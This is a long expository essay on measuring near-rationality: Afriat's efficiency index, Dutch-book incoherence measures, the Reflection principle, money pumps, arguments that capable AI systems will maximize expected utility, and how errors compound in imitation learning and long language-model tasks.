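Suppose two goods cost $1 and $1.01, and an agent buys 100 units of the more expensive one. The prices then swap, and the agent buys 100 units of the other good, which is now the more expensive one. Each time it spends $101 when the other bundle would have cost $100, so its index is about 0.99. But any agent that satisfies GARP and spends $101 at both sets of prices must spend about half its money or more on the cheaper good at least once. This agent never buys the cheaper good. Moving the two prices closer together brings the index as near to 1 as we like, but this difference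 in spending remains.

The "almost implies near" principle still applies to any fixed list of prices and budgets, so if the index is close enough to 1, some set of choices with an index of exactly 1 is nearby. But no single ε is small enough for every list, so as a claim about behaviour the theorem degrades smoothly only when the list is fixed.

### Echenique's criticism

Most empirical papers describe a consumer with an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste only makes sense relative to a goal the consumer could have reached for less, and no utility function is consistent with all of this consumer's choices. The 20% also needn't match what the consumer would have saved by buying the same bundles at better prices. In one of his examples, a consumer with an index of 0.8 spends $1 on each of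 two bundles. Buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost $1.30 in total, a saving of 35%. He recommends Polisson and Quah's more careful wording.

Echenique also argues that comparing two people's indices can be misleading. Suppose Alice and Bob each switch between two sets of preferences, one that puts 90% of spending on the second good and another that puts 90% on the first. Alice uses the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. At the prices in Echenique's example, both have an Afriat index of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst cycle, not the number of cycles. Other indices separate them. Removing one purchase makes Alice consistent, so her Houtman–Maks index is 0.9, while Bob's is 0.5. Varian's index is 0.96 for her and 0.9 for him.

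In another example, a consumer alternates between two sets of preferences over four goods, and Echenique measures the instability by the distance between the two lists of spending shares. As that distance rises from 1 to about 1.4, Afriat's index rises from 0.42 to 0.50, so the less stable consumer looks more rational. Varian's index and the money pump index have the same problem.

Researchers also have no agreed threshold for an acceptable index. Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because people know the number from significance testing.

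### Continuous or exact

Afriat's index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the agent in the first example buys (3, 4) instead of (2, 4) when the prices are $1 and $2. That bundle costs $11, and (4, 2) would have cost $8. At the earlier prices, (3, 4) would have cost exactly $10, the same as (4, 2). GARP fails, but reducing the first budget by any amount, however small, breaks the cycle, so the index is still 1. Now suppose the agent buys an extra hundredth of a unit of the first good. The new bundle would have been unaffordable at the earlier prices, so GARP holds. The table compares all three cases.

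| Index | Buys (2, 4) | Buys (3, 4) | Buys (3.01, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Varian | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Money pump | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Minimum cost | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The money pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, but it drops from 0.14 to 0 when the bundle changes by a hundredth of a unit. Afriat's index changes continuously, but this means it does not detect the violation in the middle column.

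In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests using Afriat's index to evaluate and train language models, and shows how to design experiments that avoid the problem. Exact ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from continuous distributions, each choice depends only on its own prices and budget, and the agent always spends the whole budget. Under these conditions, with probability one, the index is 1 only if GARP holds.

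Ignoring ties may also be reasonable. An Afriat index of 1 means that the strict comparisons contain no cycle. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that this holds exactly when the agent approximately maximizes a utility function, in the sense that it may overlook differences in utility below some positive threshold.

### Experiments and supermarket data

Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and their co-authors developed a now-standard experiment in which participants divide budgets between two equally likely accounts, as in the tests of expected utility above. The exchange rate between the accounts changes from round to round and acts as a price. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average Afriat index of 0.937 in the 2007 version of the experiment and 0.881 in a 2014 version.

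Grocery records give similar or higher values. Echenique, Lee and Shum used scanner data on the food purchases of 494 households. The average Afriat index in this dataset is 0.976, and Dean and Martin found 0.99 in theirs. In the first dataset, 396 households violated GARP. Kader's estimate of the money pump index for those households averages 0.061, so a trader could have extracted about 6% of the spending in a typical cycle. The highest value for any household is 0.28. Echenique, Lee and Shum concluded that most of the violations were small and that, allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that consumers are rational.

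Chen and colleagues measured the same people in both settings. They invited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 choices in a version of the Choi–Kariv experiment, and compared the results with each person's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. The average Afriat index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, and 28.2% of people had no violations in the experiment, compared with 15.5% in the supermarket. But there was essentially no correlation between a person's scores in the two settings, whether measured by the Afriat, Houtman–Maks, money pump or minimum cost index. A high score in one setting is therefore little evidence that the same person is consistent elsewhere.

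In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. This time the scores did correlate, at 0.41 between the risky and social choices, 0.31 between risky and food, and 0.25 between social and food. Chen and colleagues suspect that people partly used the same rules of thumb because the tasks looked alike. About a quarter of participants, for example, consistently chose options near the middle when the two prices were similar. A rule of thumb can produce a perfect score, since someone who always spends half the budget on each good never violates GARP, whatever their reasons.

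Conversely, some violations may come from changing tastes. The supermarket customers had detectably different preferences in spring than in fall and winter, apparently because they favoured vegetables more in spring. A consumer who sensibly buys what is in season can violate GARP, because the test assumes one fixed utility function for the whole period.

### How often random choice would pass

A high index means little if an agent choosing at random would also get one. In the earlier example, the prices are $2 and $1, then $1 and $2, and the agent has $10 to spend each time. If it picks a random point on each budget line, it violates GARP only when each bundle would have been affordable at the other pair of prices. A third of the points on each line meet this condition, so the agent violates GARP with probability 1/9 and satisfies it about 89% of the time.

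If two budgets have the same prices but one is larger, a violation is impossible, because the agent could not have afforded the bundle chosen from the larger budget on the smaller one. This problem is common in consumption data, where budget lines may not cross enough for the test to detect violations.

More observations make departures from utility maximization easier to detect, because additional purchases can create cycles but never remove them. For the same reason, indices from datasets of different lengths aren't comparable. Chen and colleagues found that the supermarket customers' average index was about 0.995 over six months from a single season, 0.98 over a full year and 0.946 over two years.

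To measure the power of their test, Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants who chose at random in all 22 rounds of the first experiment. Only 1.5% had an Afriat index above 0.9. For the supermarket data, they simulated random choices 100 times using each customer's actual budgets, and the average simulated index was above 0.9 for only 6.2% of customers. Real choices were clearly more consistent than the random ones in both settings.

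Uniformly random choice is an easy benchmark to beat, though, since people have habits. Laurens Cherchye and co-authors proposed a stricter test, which keeps each person's budgets but shuffles that person's chosen spending shares among those budgets. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions have a higher index than the person's real choices, the person counts as an approximate utility maximizer. By this standard, 77% of participants qualified in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket, even though the average indices were almost identical.

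No benchmark based on random choice can fully separate an agent's consistency from the budgets it faced. In Echenique's example with three goods, a consumer first spends 98% of the budget on the second good and later 98% on the third. If the prices are (1, 1, 0.1) and then (1, 0.1, 1), the Afriat index is about 0.2. If the later prices are (0.1, 1, 1) instead, there is no violation. Simulated random choice gives the same results for both pairs of prices, because relabelling the goods turns one pair into the other.

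## Slightly incoherent probabilities and the sure losses they allow

A trader can profit from inconsistencies in an agent's beliefs as well as in its choices. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money in every possible outcome.

In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified an agent's degree of belief in an event with the price at which the agent would bet on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he called degrees of belief incoherent if they allow a Dutch book and coherent if they don't. Suppose an agent states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for events E₁, …, Eₙ. De Finetti's theorem is that no Dutch book exists against the agent if and only if some probability distribution over the possible states of the world gives every event its stated probability. One direction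 is easy to prove, because if such a distribution exists, every bet at the agent's prices has an expected value of zero under it, so no combination of bets can lose in every state.

### The size of a Dutch book

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. A trader sells it two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The agent pays $1.10 and gets back $1, so it loses 10 cents whatever the weather. Twice as many tickets would double the loss, so to measure the incoherence we have to divide the loss by the size of the bets. If each $1 ticket counts as a stake of $1, the agent loses 5 cents per dollar staked.

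In general, let bᵢ be the number of tickets on Eᵢ that the trader buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. Andrews defines the guaranteed loss per unit of total stake as

L(p) = max over b of min over states ω of Σbᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), subject to Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if Eᵢ happens in state ω and 0 otherwise. This is a linear program. In the example, if the trader sells s tickets on rain and 1 − s on no rain, the profit is 0.5 − 0.9s if it rains and 1.1s − 0.5 if it doesn't. The smaller of the two is largest at s = 1/2, where both are 0.05.

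The same number also measures how far the agent's probabilities are from coherent ones:

1. The trader's lowest profit in any state equals the lowest expected profit under any probability distribution π over states, because an average can't be below the lowest value. So L(p) is the max over b of the min over π of Σbᵢ(π(Eᵢ) − pᵢ).
2. This sum is linear in b and in π, and both vary over compact, convex sets. Von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore lets us swap the max and the min.
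3. Once π is fixed, the trader does best by putting the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between π(Eᵢ) and pᵢ.
4. So L(p) is the min over π of the largest |π(Eᵢ) − pᵢ|.

The sure loss per dollar staked equals the largest change to any single probability needed to reach the nearest coherent assignment. In the example, that assignment is (0.55, 0.45), and both probabilities change by 0.05. In *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (2014), De Bona and Finger prove a version that also covers probability intervals and conditional probabilities, and they note that Robert Nau had similar results in 1981.

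De Finetti's theorem is therefore smooth, with δ(ε) = ε. The bound is exact, and unlike the bounds for expected utility it doesn't grow with the number of events. But it covers only the events the agent was asked about. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.0102 to each of 100 mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen. Each probability is 0.0002 too high, so L is 0.0002. Someone who adds up fifty of them to get the probability of a larger event gets 0.51 instead of 0.50, an error fifty times as large.

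Finding the nearest coherent assignment can also be hard. With n basic statements there are up to 2ⁿ states. De Bona and Finger note that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, although existing algorithms can handle large problems. Logical induction, a theory of beliefs about unproved mathematical statements, is built on a related test of what a trader could earn, and so are some checks on the forecasts of language models.

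### What counts as the size of a bet

In the example with 100 outcomes, a trader can sell the agent one ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.02 and pay out $1. L measures this 2-cent profit against a stake of $100, but the agent paid only $1.02 and lost about 2% of it.

*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) compares several ways of measuring stakes. The size of a single bet can be its face value, the most the agent could lose on it, or the most the opponent could lose. The size of a combination of bets can be the sum of the individual sizes or the largest of them. Here are the six resulting measures for the agent with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5.

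| Size of a single bet | Sizes added up | Largest size only |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of the ticket | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Most the agent could lose | 0.091 | 0.167 |
| Most the opponent could lose | 0.111 | 0.20 |

So the same beliefs can have a score of 0.05 or 0.20. Some of the other measures are also distances. De Bona and Finger show that if each ticket has its own limit of $1, the sure loss equals the total change needed to reach coherence, here 0.1. If we instead limit the sum of the most the agent could lose on each ticket, the sure loss as a percentage of that limit equals the smallest percentage by which the agent would have to cut all its buying prices to become coherent, here 9.1%.

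The choice of measure can determine whether an agent's score approaches zero as its probabilities approach coherence. Suppose an agent gives an impossible event a probability of ε and pays ε dollars for a ticket that would pay $1 if the event happened. Measured by face value, its score is ε, which shrinks to zero as ε does. By the second row of the table, its score is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is zero, because the agent loses everything it put at risk. By the third row, the score is infinite for every positive ε, because the opponent risks nothing. Schervish and colleagues give an equivalent example and report that the face-value measures are always continuous when the list of possible bets is finite.

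They also apply their measures to a common statistical practice. A statistician tests whether the mean of a normal distribution is 0 or 1, and always accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0, however noisy the data are. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this is the best test for someone who starts out 75.9% sure that the mean is 0 when the standard deviation is 1, but 66.8% sure when it is 2. A trader who exploits the difference can guarantee a profit of up to 8.3% of the most the statistician could lose.

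The philosopher Julia Staffel objects to measures that add up the stakes, because they register only an agent's worst inconsistency. An agent that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 on each of a hundred unrelated questions still has an L of 0.05, since a hundred Dutch books earn no more per dollar than one. Staffel proposed a fixed stake for every bet instead. De Bona and Finger found that fixed stakes miss some incoherent agents. Suppose an agent gives 0.3 to rain in Boston, 0.3 to rain in New York, 0.3 to rain in both and 0.2 to rain in exactly one. The first two numbers should add up to twice the third plus the fourth, which is 0.8, but they add up to 0.6. To exploit this, the trader needs two tickets on "both" for every ticket on each of the other events. De Bona and Finger therefore allow any stake up to a limit of 1 per bet. Under that rule, this agent loses 0.1, and the agent with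 a hundred inconsistent pairs loses 10.

### Whether it is better to be less incoherent

Full coherence can be too hard to compute, so it matters whether getting closer to it helps. One benefit is a smaller sure loss, but few agents ever face a Dutch book.

De Finetti also argued for coherence from accuracy. He scored an assignment of probabilities by adding up the squared distance of each probability from the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For every incoherent assignment, some coherent one has a lower score in every state. In the rain example, the incoherent agent scores 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't, while (0.55, 0.45) scores 0.405 and 0.605. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which other scoring rules lead to the same notion of coherence.

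The improvement of 0.005 equals the squared distance between the two assignments, 0.05² + 0.05². In general, let q be the coherent assignment nearest to p, and let D² be the sum of the squared differences between them. Moving from p to q lowers the score by at least D² in every state. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the coherent assignments form a convex set and the angle at q between p and any state is at least 90 degrees. No other assignment can guarantee a larger improvement, because if the states have the probabilities in q, no assignment has an expected improvement over p of more than D². The guaranteed improvement is therefore quadratic in the size of the errors. If the two probabilities were each off by 0.005 instead of 0.05, it would be only 0.00005.

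Staffel, partly in joint work with Glauber De Bona, argues that moving only part of the way to coherence is worthwhile too. As Konek summarizes her argument in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, there is always some nudge towards coherence that is certain to improve accuracy and also reduces exposure to Dutch books, though Konek thinks the argument needs a small adjustment. With squared distances, moving a fraction λ of the way from p to q improves the score by at least (2λ − λ²)D² in every state and reduces L by at least the fraction λ. Going halfway, to (0.575, 0.475), halves the sure loss to 0.025 and gives three quarters of the guaranteed gain in accuracy.

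This is weaker than the claim that less incoherent beliefs are better. The agent at (0.6, 0.5) has a larger sure loss than one at (0.3, 0.71), whose sure loss is only 0.005. The second agent scores much worse than the first if it rains (0.99 against 0.41) and much better if it doesn't (0.17 against 0.61). The second agent gives up a smaller amount of guaranteed accuracy, but it takes a further argument to show that its beliefs are better in any sense that matters before anyone knows the weather.

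The right small adjustment may also be hard to find. Suppose the first agent also gives a probability of 0.6 to "rain and wind". It notices that 0.6 and 0.5 add up to more than 1, so it lowers its probability of rain to 0.5. But now it considers rain and wind together more likely than rain alone, and its sure loss is still 0.05. To be sure that an adjustment reduces the loss, the agent has to look at all its probabilities together, and it may not have the computing power to do that.

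### Conditional probabilities given rare events

The standard rule for learning from evidence is conditionalization. An agent that learns B should adopt its old conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B), as its new probability for A. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out that this rule is undefined for incoherent starting probabilities, and they extend a Dutch book argument to find a standard that any agent's updating plan can meet. Even when two agents are both coherent, dividing by a small P(B) can turn a tiny difference between their starting probabilities into a large difference between their updated ones.

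Suppose two people think there is a 0.00102 probability that a fire alarm will go off tonight. One gives "alarm and fire" a probability of 0.00001, and the other gives it 0.00101. These differ by only 0.001, but if the alarm goes off, the first person thinks there is about a 1% chance of a fire (0.00001/0.00102), and the second thinks there is about a 99% chance (0.00101/0.00102).

If P(A and B) and P(B) are each off by at most ε, the conditional probability is off by at most 2ε/P(B). For any fixed B with positive probability, this bound shrinks in proportion to ε, so the theorem is smooth. But it is abrupt as a claim about all conditional probabilities together, because for any positive ε, however small, the error can be as large as 1 when P(B) is below ε.

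An agent can badly misstate a probability conditional on a rare event and still face only a tiny sure loss. Suppose an agent states that P(alarm) = 0.00102, P(alarm and fire) = 0.00001 and P(fire | alarm) = 0.99. The first two numbers imply that the third should be about 0.01. But a bet on a conditional probability is called off if the condition fails, so De Bona and Finger's measures weight an error in a conditional probability by the probability of the condition. The agent's sure loss is therefore only $0.00033 per dollar staked. If P(alarm) were zero, the agent could state any probabilities conditional on the alarm without a sure loss in their system, although de Finetti also developed a stricter version of coherence that rules some of these out. A very small sure loss therefore doesn't mean that the agent will respond sensibly to a rare event.

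### Trusting one's future beliefs

A trader can also exploit an agent that plans to update wrongly. Suppose the agent's current P(A | E) is n, but after learning E it will set its probability for A to r. If its probability for E is d, a trader who bets with it before and after it learns whether E is true can guarantee a profit of d|r − n| on a $1 ticket. With the fire alarm numbers, the profit is a tenth of a cent.

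In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a similar argument to defend a principle called Reflection. It requires that if you suppose your later probability for A will be r, your present probability for A on that supposition is also r:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

This looks wrong in many cases. In one, from David Christensen, you know you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. You shouldn't be 99% sure of it now just because you will be later.

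Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, shows that Reflection does follow from the probability axioms and some idealizing assumptions if you are certain that you will conditionalize on true evidence. For everyone else, Briggs derives a corrected version:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which you expect r to overstate the probability your evidence will support. For each body of evidence you might have when your probability for A reaches r, you subtract from r the probability that your present beliefs assign to A given that evidence and the fact that you reached r. Dᵣ is the average of these differences.

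In one of Briggs's examples, you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he guesses. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he says. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. Your current probability for heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should therefore be 0.95 rather than 1, so Dᵣ is 0.05.

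Briggs concludes that an agent who is nearly certain of conditionalizing properly should nearly obey Reflection. If you think that, given that you reach r, the chance you got there by a mistake is at most η, then Dᵣ is at most η in size.

Even when mistakes are unlikely overall, a particular future belief may need a large correction. Briggs considers a version of the drug example in which some astonishing piece of evidence, such as God announcing that you can fly, would justify the 99% belief. Suppose you think there is one chance in a million of that, and one in a thousand that someone will slip you the drug. You are then 99.9% sure that you will update properly. But if you end up 99% sure that you can fly, the drug is almost certainly the reason. Dᵣ is about 0.988, so your present probability that you can fly, given that you will have this belief, should be about 0.002. An overall chance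 of error of η guarantees only that your present probability for A is within η of the average of your possible future ones. The correction for a particular future belief that you consider unlikely can be almost as large as the belief itself.

Anyone who violates Reflection is still open to a Dutch book, with a sure loss of |Dᵣ| times the probability of reaching r. In the Persi example this is 2.5 cents on a $1 ticket. Briggs argues that this loss reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. Bets that expose incoherence would lose the agent money in every possible state of the world, including those where the agent has different beliefs. The bets in the Persi example lose you money only in states where you hold your actual beliefs, including the suspicion that you will trust him too much. That suspicion is correct, and if Persi's testimony is worth hearing anyway, you have no reason to forgo it to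 avoid the loss.

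## Whether small errors add up over many decisions

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement. If it starts with C, a trader can charge it to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. The agent accepts each trade but ends up with C again and less money, which is why such a cycle is called a money pump. The money pump index measures the loss from one pass through the cycle, but a trader can repeat it. If each trade costs the agent 0.1% of its remaining wealth, the first round of three costs about 0.3%, but 1,000 trades cost 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

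If each trade costs an agent a fraction ε of its current wealth, T trades cost at most εT of its original wealth. For a fixed number of trades, the total loss therefore shrinks to zero as ε does. But for any positive ε, however small, the agent loses 95% of its wealth after about 3/ε trades.

A loss of this kind needs several things at once:

- An opponent must know about the cycle, want to exploit it and be able to. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that odd preferences about a rare mineral are useless to a trader who has none of the mineral.
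- The errors must all go in the same direction.
- The offers must keep coming. If only one decision in a thousand gives the trader an opening, 1,000 decisions cost the agent about 0.1%.
- The agent must neither remember nor adapt. Money-pump arguments usually assume "decision-tree separability", under which only the outcomes an agent can still reach matter to its choice, and its past choices don't. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions this assumption. An agent that notices the pattern after one round and refuses to continue loses 0.3%.

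Errors in both directions partly cancel. Suppose an agent misprices each trade by 0.1% of its starting wealth, and is equally likely to overpay or underpay, independently each time. The standard deviation of its total error is then 0.1% times the square root of the number of trades, or about 3% after 1,000 trades. Even a slight bias eventually exceeds this noise. If the agent also overpays by 0.001% on average, the total bias exceeds the standard deviation after 10,000 trades. An opponent can also create a bias by accepting only the trades mispriced in its own favour. It would accept about 500 of 1,000 randomly mispriced trades, and if the agent lost 0.1% of its current wealth on each, it would lose about 39% of its wealth overall.

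Learning can limit the total loss if it makes errors shrink fast enough. If the agent's nth error costs 0.1%/n² of its starting wealth, all its errors together cost less than 0.17%, however long it keeps trading. If the nth error costs 0.1%/n instead, the total has no upper limit, though it grows very slowly and reaches only about 1.4% after a million errors.

### The argument from exploitation to expected utility

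Bales reconstructs an argument, inspired by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that highly capable AI systems will maximize expected utility. The first premise is that an opponent can inflict a sure loss on any agent that violates one of the axioms of expected utility. The second is that capable systems won't be open to such losses, because people, competition and other AI systems will all have helped make them competent. If both premises are true, these systems will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximize expected utility.

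The first premise fails for continuity. In the 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed.

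Completeness is more controversial. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer to avoid choosing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses, and the Dutch book theorems constrain beliefs but not preferences. Preferences can also be incomplete without containing a cycle. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and adding $100 to the Lisbon salary doesn't change this. An indifferent agent would prefer Lisbon once the $100 was added, so this agent isn't indifferent but has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

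A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the Lisbon job plus $100, swaps it for Oslo, then swaps Oslo for Lisbon without the $100. Its preferences permit both swaps but require neither. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. It may still swap for Oslo, but it then refuses to go back to Lisbon without the $100. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and how it will respond to them, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. The agent avoids the loss by remembering its past choices, without having to complete its preferences.

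John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences would still gain by completing them. In their example, two people share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy more than either and the other likes it less than either. They therefore refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, even though the two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could agree to give up their vetoes on each swap with its own probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch, and note that their traders plan ahead when making the agreement but not when trading.

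In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blames the loss on the veto rule. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can make both swaps if it sees them coming. If it doesn't, it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth answers that even an agent that thinks ahead rarely knows which trades it will be offered. Thornley suggests that such an agent can treat the first swap as a lottery over what might follow. If it has no preference between that lottery and its current option, neither choice is dominated. He grants that a designer who thinks ahead might do better by completing the preferences of an agent that doesn't, provided the designer thinks some sequences of offers are more likely than others. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training could complete the preferences instead of a designer.

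Sami Petersen proves a general version of Thornley's claim in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, the agent compares whole plans, discards any that are worse than another, and breaks ties against plans that were dominated earlier. It never ends up with a dominated plan, even under uncertainty. Wentworth objects in the comments on the paper that, once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that an agent that picks Oslo today might pick Lisbon if it faced the same choice again, which an agent that strictly preferred Oslo wouldn't do. Both points seem right. An observer would have to see the agent face the choice more than once to detect the gap in its preferences, and even then might not.

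Uncertainty could still expose agents with incomplete preferences to money pumps. According to *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, any plausible decision theory for these agents will violate transitivity, and so leave them open to such pumps, if it forbids them from preferring one option to another that never does worse. Petersen's theorems don't require transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, so his rule may still protect some intransitive agents.

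### How strong the pressure is

Bales doubts the second premise too. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can make a board prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if every member is consistent. Immunity to money pumps has limited benefits, because an opponent who can't exploit a cycle can often still use false information, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market. Achieving it also takes effort that could go into learning about the stock market instead, and exactly maximizing expected utility is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes finely between possible states of the world. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He finds it more plausible that exploitation will push capable systems towards approximately maximizing expected utility, especially in common situations and those where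 exploitation is a serious risk.

Katja Grace reaches a similar view in an essay for AI Impacts, responding to Rohin Shah's observation that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground could have a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. If the creature has conflicting preferences and can notice and correct them, it has an incentive to do so, and its behaviour will change. She guesses that this makes agents more goal-directed but says nobody knows how strong the force is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, as the Allais paradox shows.

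If an agent expects to face M money-pump trades and lose ε on each, removing the inconsistency that exposes it to them is worth about Mε, so the agent gains only if removing it costs less than that. A tiny inconsistency may therefore be worth fixing if it affects a daily decision. But even strong pressure to be coherent can leave an agent very incoherent in situations that almost never arise, because fixing those inconsistencies may not be worthwhile.

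Grace also worries that even slight incoherence might, in principle, make an agent value everything at any price. If an agent will buy apples at $1.001 and sell them at $1, a chain of trades it accepts can take it from any amount of money to almost any smaller amount. This conclusion assumes no limit on the number of trades, since each round trip loses a tenth of a cent and losing $1,000 takes a million of them.

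### How shortfalls accumulate when each decision affects the next

In a money pump, the agent returns to the same position after every round. More often, a decision changes which situations the agent faces later. Let V(s) be the most an agent can expect to earn from situation s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be what it can expect to earn if it takes action a now and acts perfectly afterwards. The shortfall of that action is V(s) − Q(s, a).

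According to the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002, the agent's total expected loss is exactly the sum of its expected shortfalls. This follows from replacing a perfect agent's decisions with the actual agent's, one at a time, from first to last. Each replacement lowers expected earnings by the expected shortfall of that decision, and after the last one the actual agent is making every decision.

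An agent with an expected shortfall of at most ε at each of T decisions therefore loses at most εT in total. No action is better than the best one, so shortfalls are never negative and can't cancel each other as pricing errors can. The lemma averages over the situations the agent reaches, and each shortfall includes all the later consequences of an action. An action that loses no immediate reward but makes a large later reward unreachable has a large shortfall.

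Discounting limits how much small errors can add up. If each step is discounted by a factor of γ, the weights on successive shortfalls sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Suppose an agent estimates every Q(s, a) to within η and takes the action with the highest estimate. Like the adviser who maximizes a nearby utility, it can lose up to 2η per decision, so its total discounted loss is at most 2η/(1 − γ). With η = 0.01, that bound is 0.2 when γ = 0.9, 2 when γ = 0.99 and 20 when γ = 0.999. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), so the loss in each of these examples is at most 2% of that maximum.

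### Imitating an expert

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. Its error rate covers only the situations that the expert reached. After one mistake, the agent may be somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of the road when driving, and the recordings don't show what to do there.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can therefore grow with the square of the horizon T. If the agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and then loses up to 1 at every remaining step, its expected loss can be of order εT². Here are the expected losses when ε = 0.001 for an agent that loses 1 per mistake and recovers at once, and for one that never recovers.

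| Decisions | Recovers at once | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a method in 2011 that addresses this problem through interactive correction. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reached with the right decisions, and the learner trains on those labels too. The error rate is now measured on the learner's own situations, so the performance difference lemma applies. If no single mistake adds more than u to the total loss, the loss is at most uεT, which is linear in the horizon T as long as u stays fixed. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u grows with T and the bound becomes quadratic again.

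Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), showed that recorded demonstrations can be enough to avoid the quadratic growth. A simple case illustrates why:

1. Suppose the learner has a list of N deterministic rules, one of which is the expert's, and picks any rule that reproduces all the decisions in n demonstrated episodes.
2. A rule that departs from the expert's decisions in a fraction p of episodes passes this test with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ.
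3. The probability that any rule this bad passes is therefore at most Ne⁻ᵖⁿ, which equals 1% when p = ln(100N)/n.
4. Learner and expert are in the same situations until the learner's first departure, so the learner also departs in less than a fraction p of its own episodes. If the rewards in an episode always total between 0 and R, it loses less than pR.

With a million rules and 1,000 demonstrations, p is 1.8%, whether an episode lasts ten decisions or ten million. The quadratic bound holds the error rate per decision fixed as episodes get longer. But longer demonstrations contain more decisions, so a rule that reproduces every demonstration must have a lower error rate per decision.

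Foster, Block and Misra prove this for much more general learners, including neural networks. Their bound does not depend on the horizon if the range of total rewards stays fixed and the set of rules does not become more complex as the horizon grows. If each decision can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, ln N grows with T and adds another factor of T. The results also assume that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour, which may not be true of a small model copying a larger one or a person.

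### Language models on long tasks

If a language model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct mistakes, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. It has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps therefore lets the model finish tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

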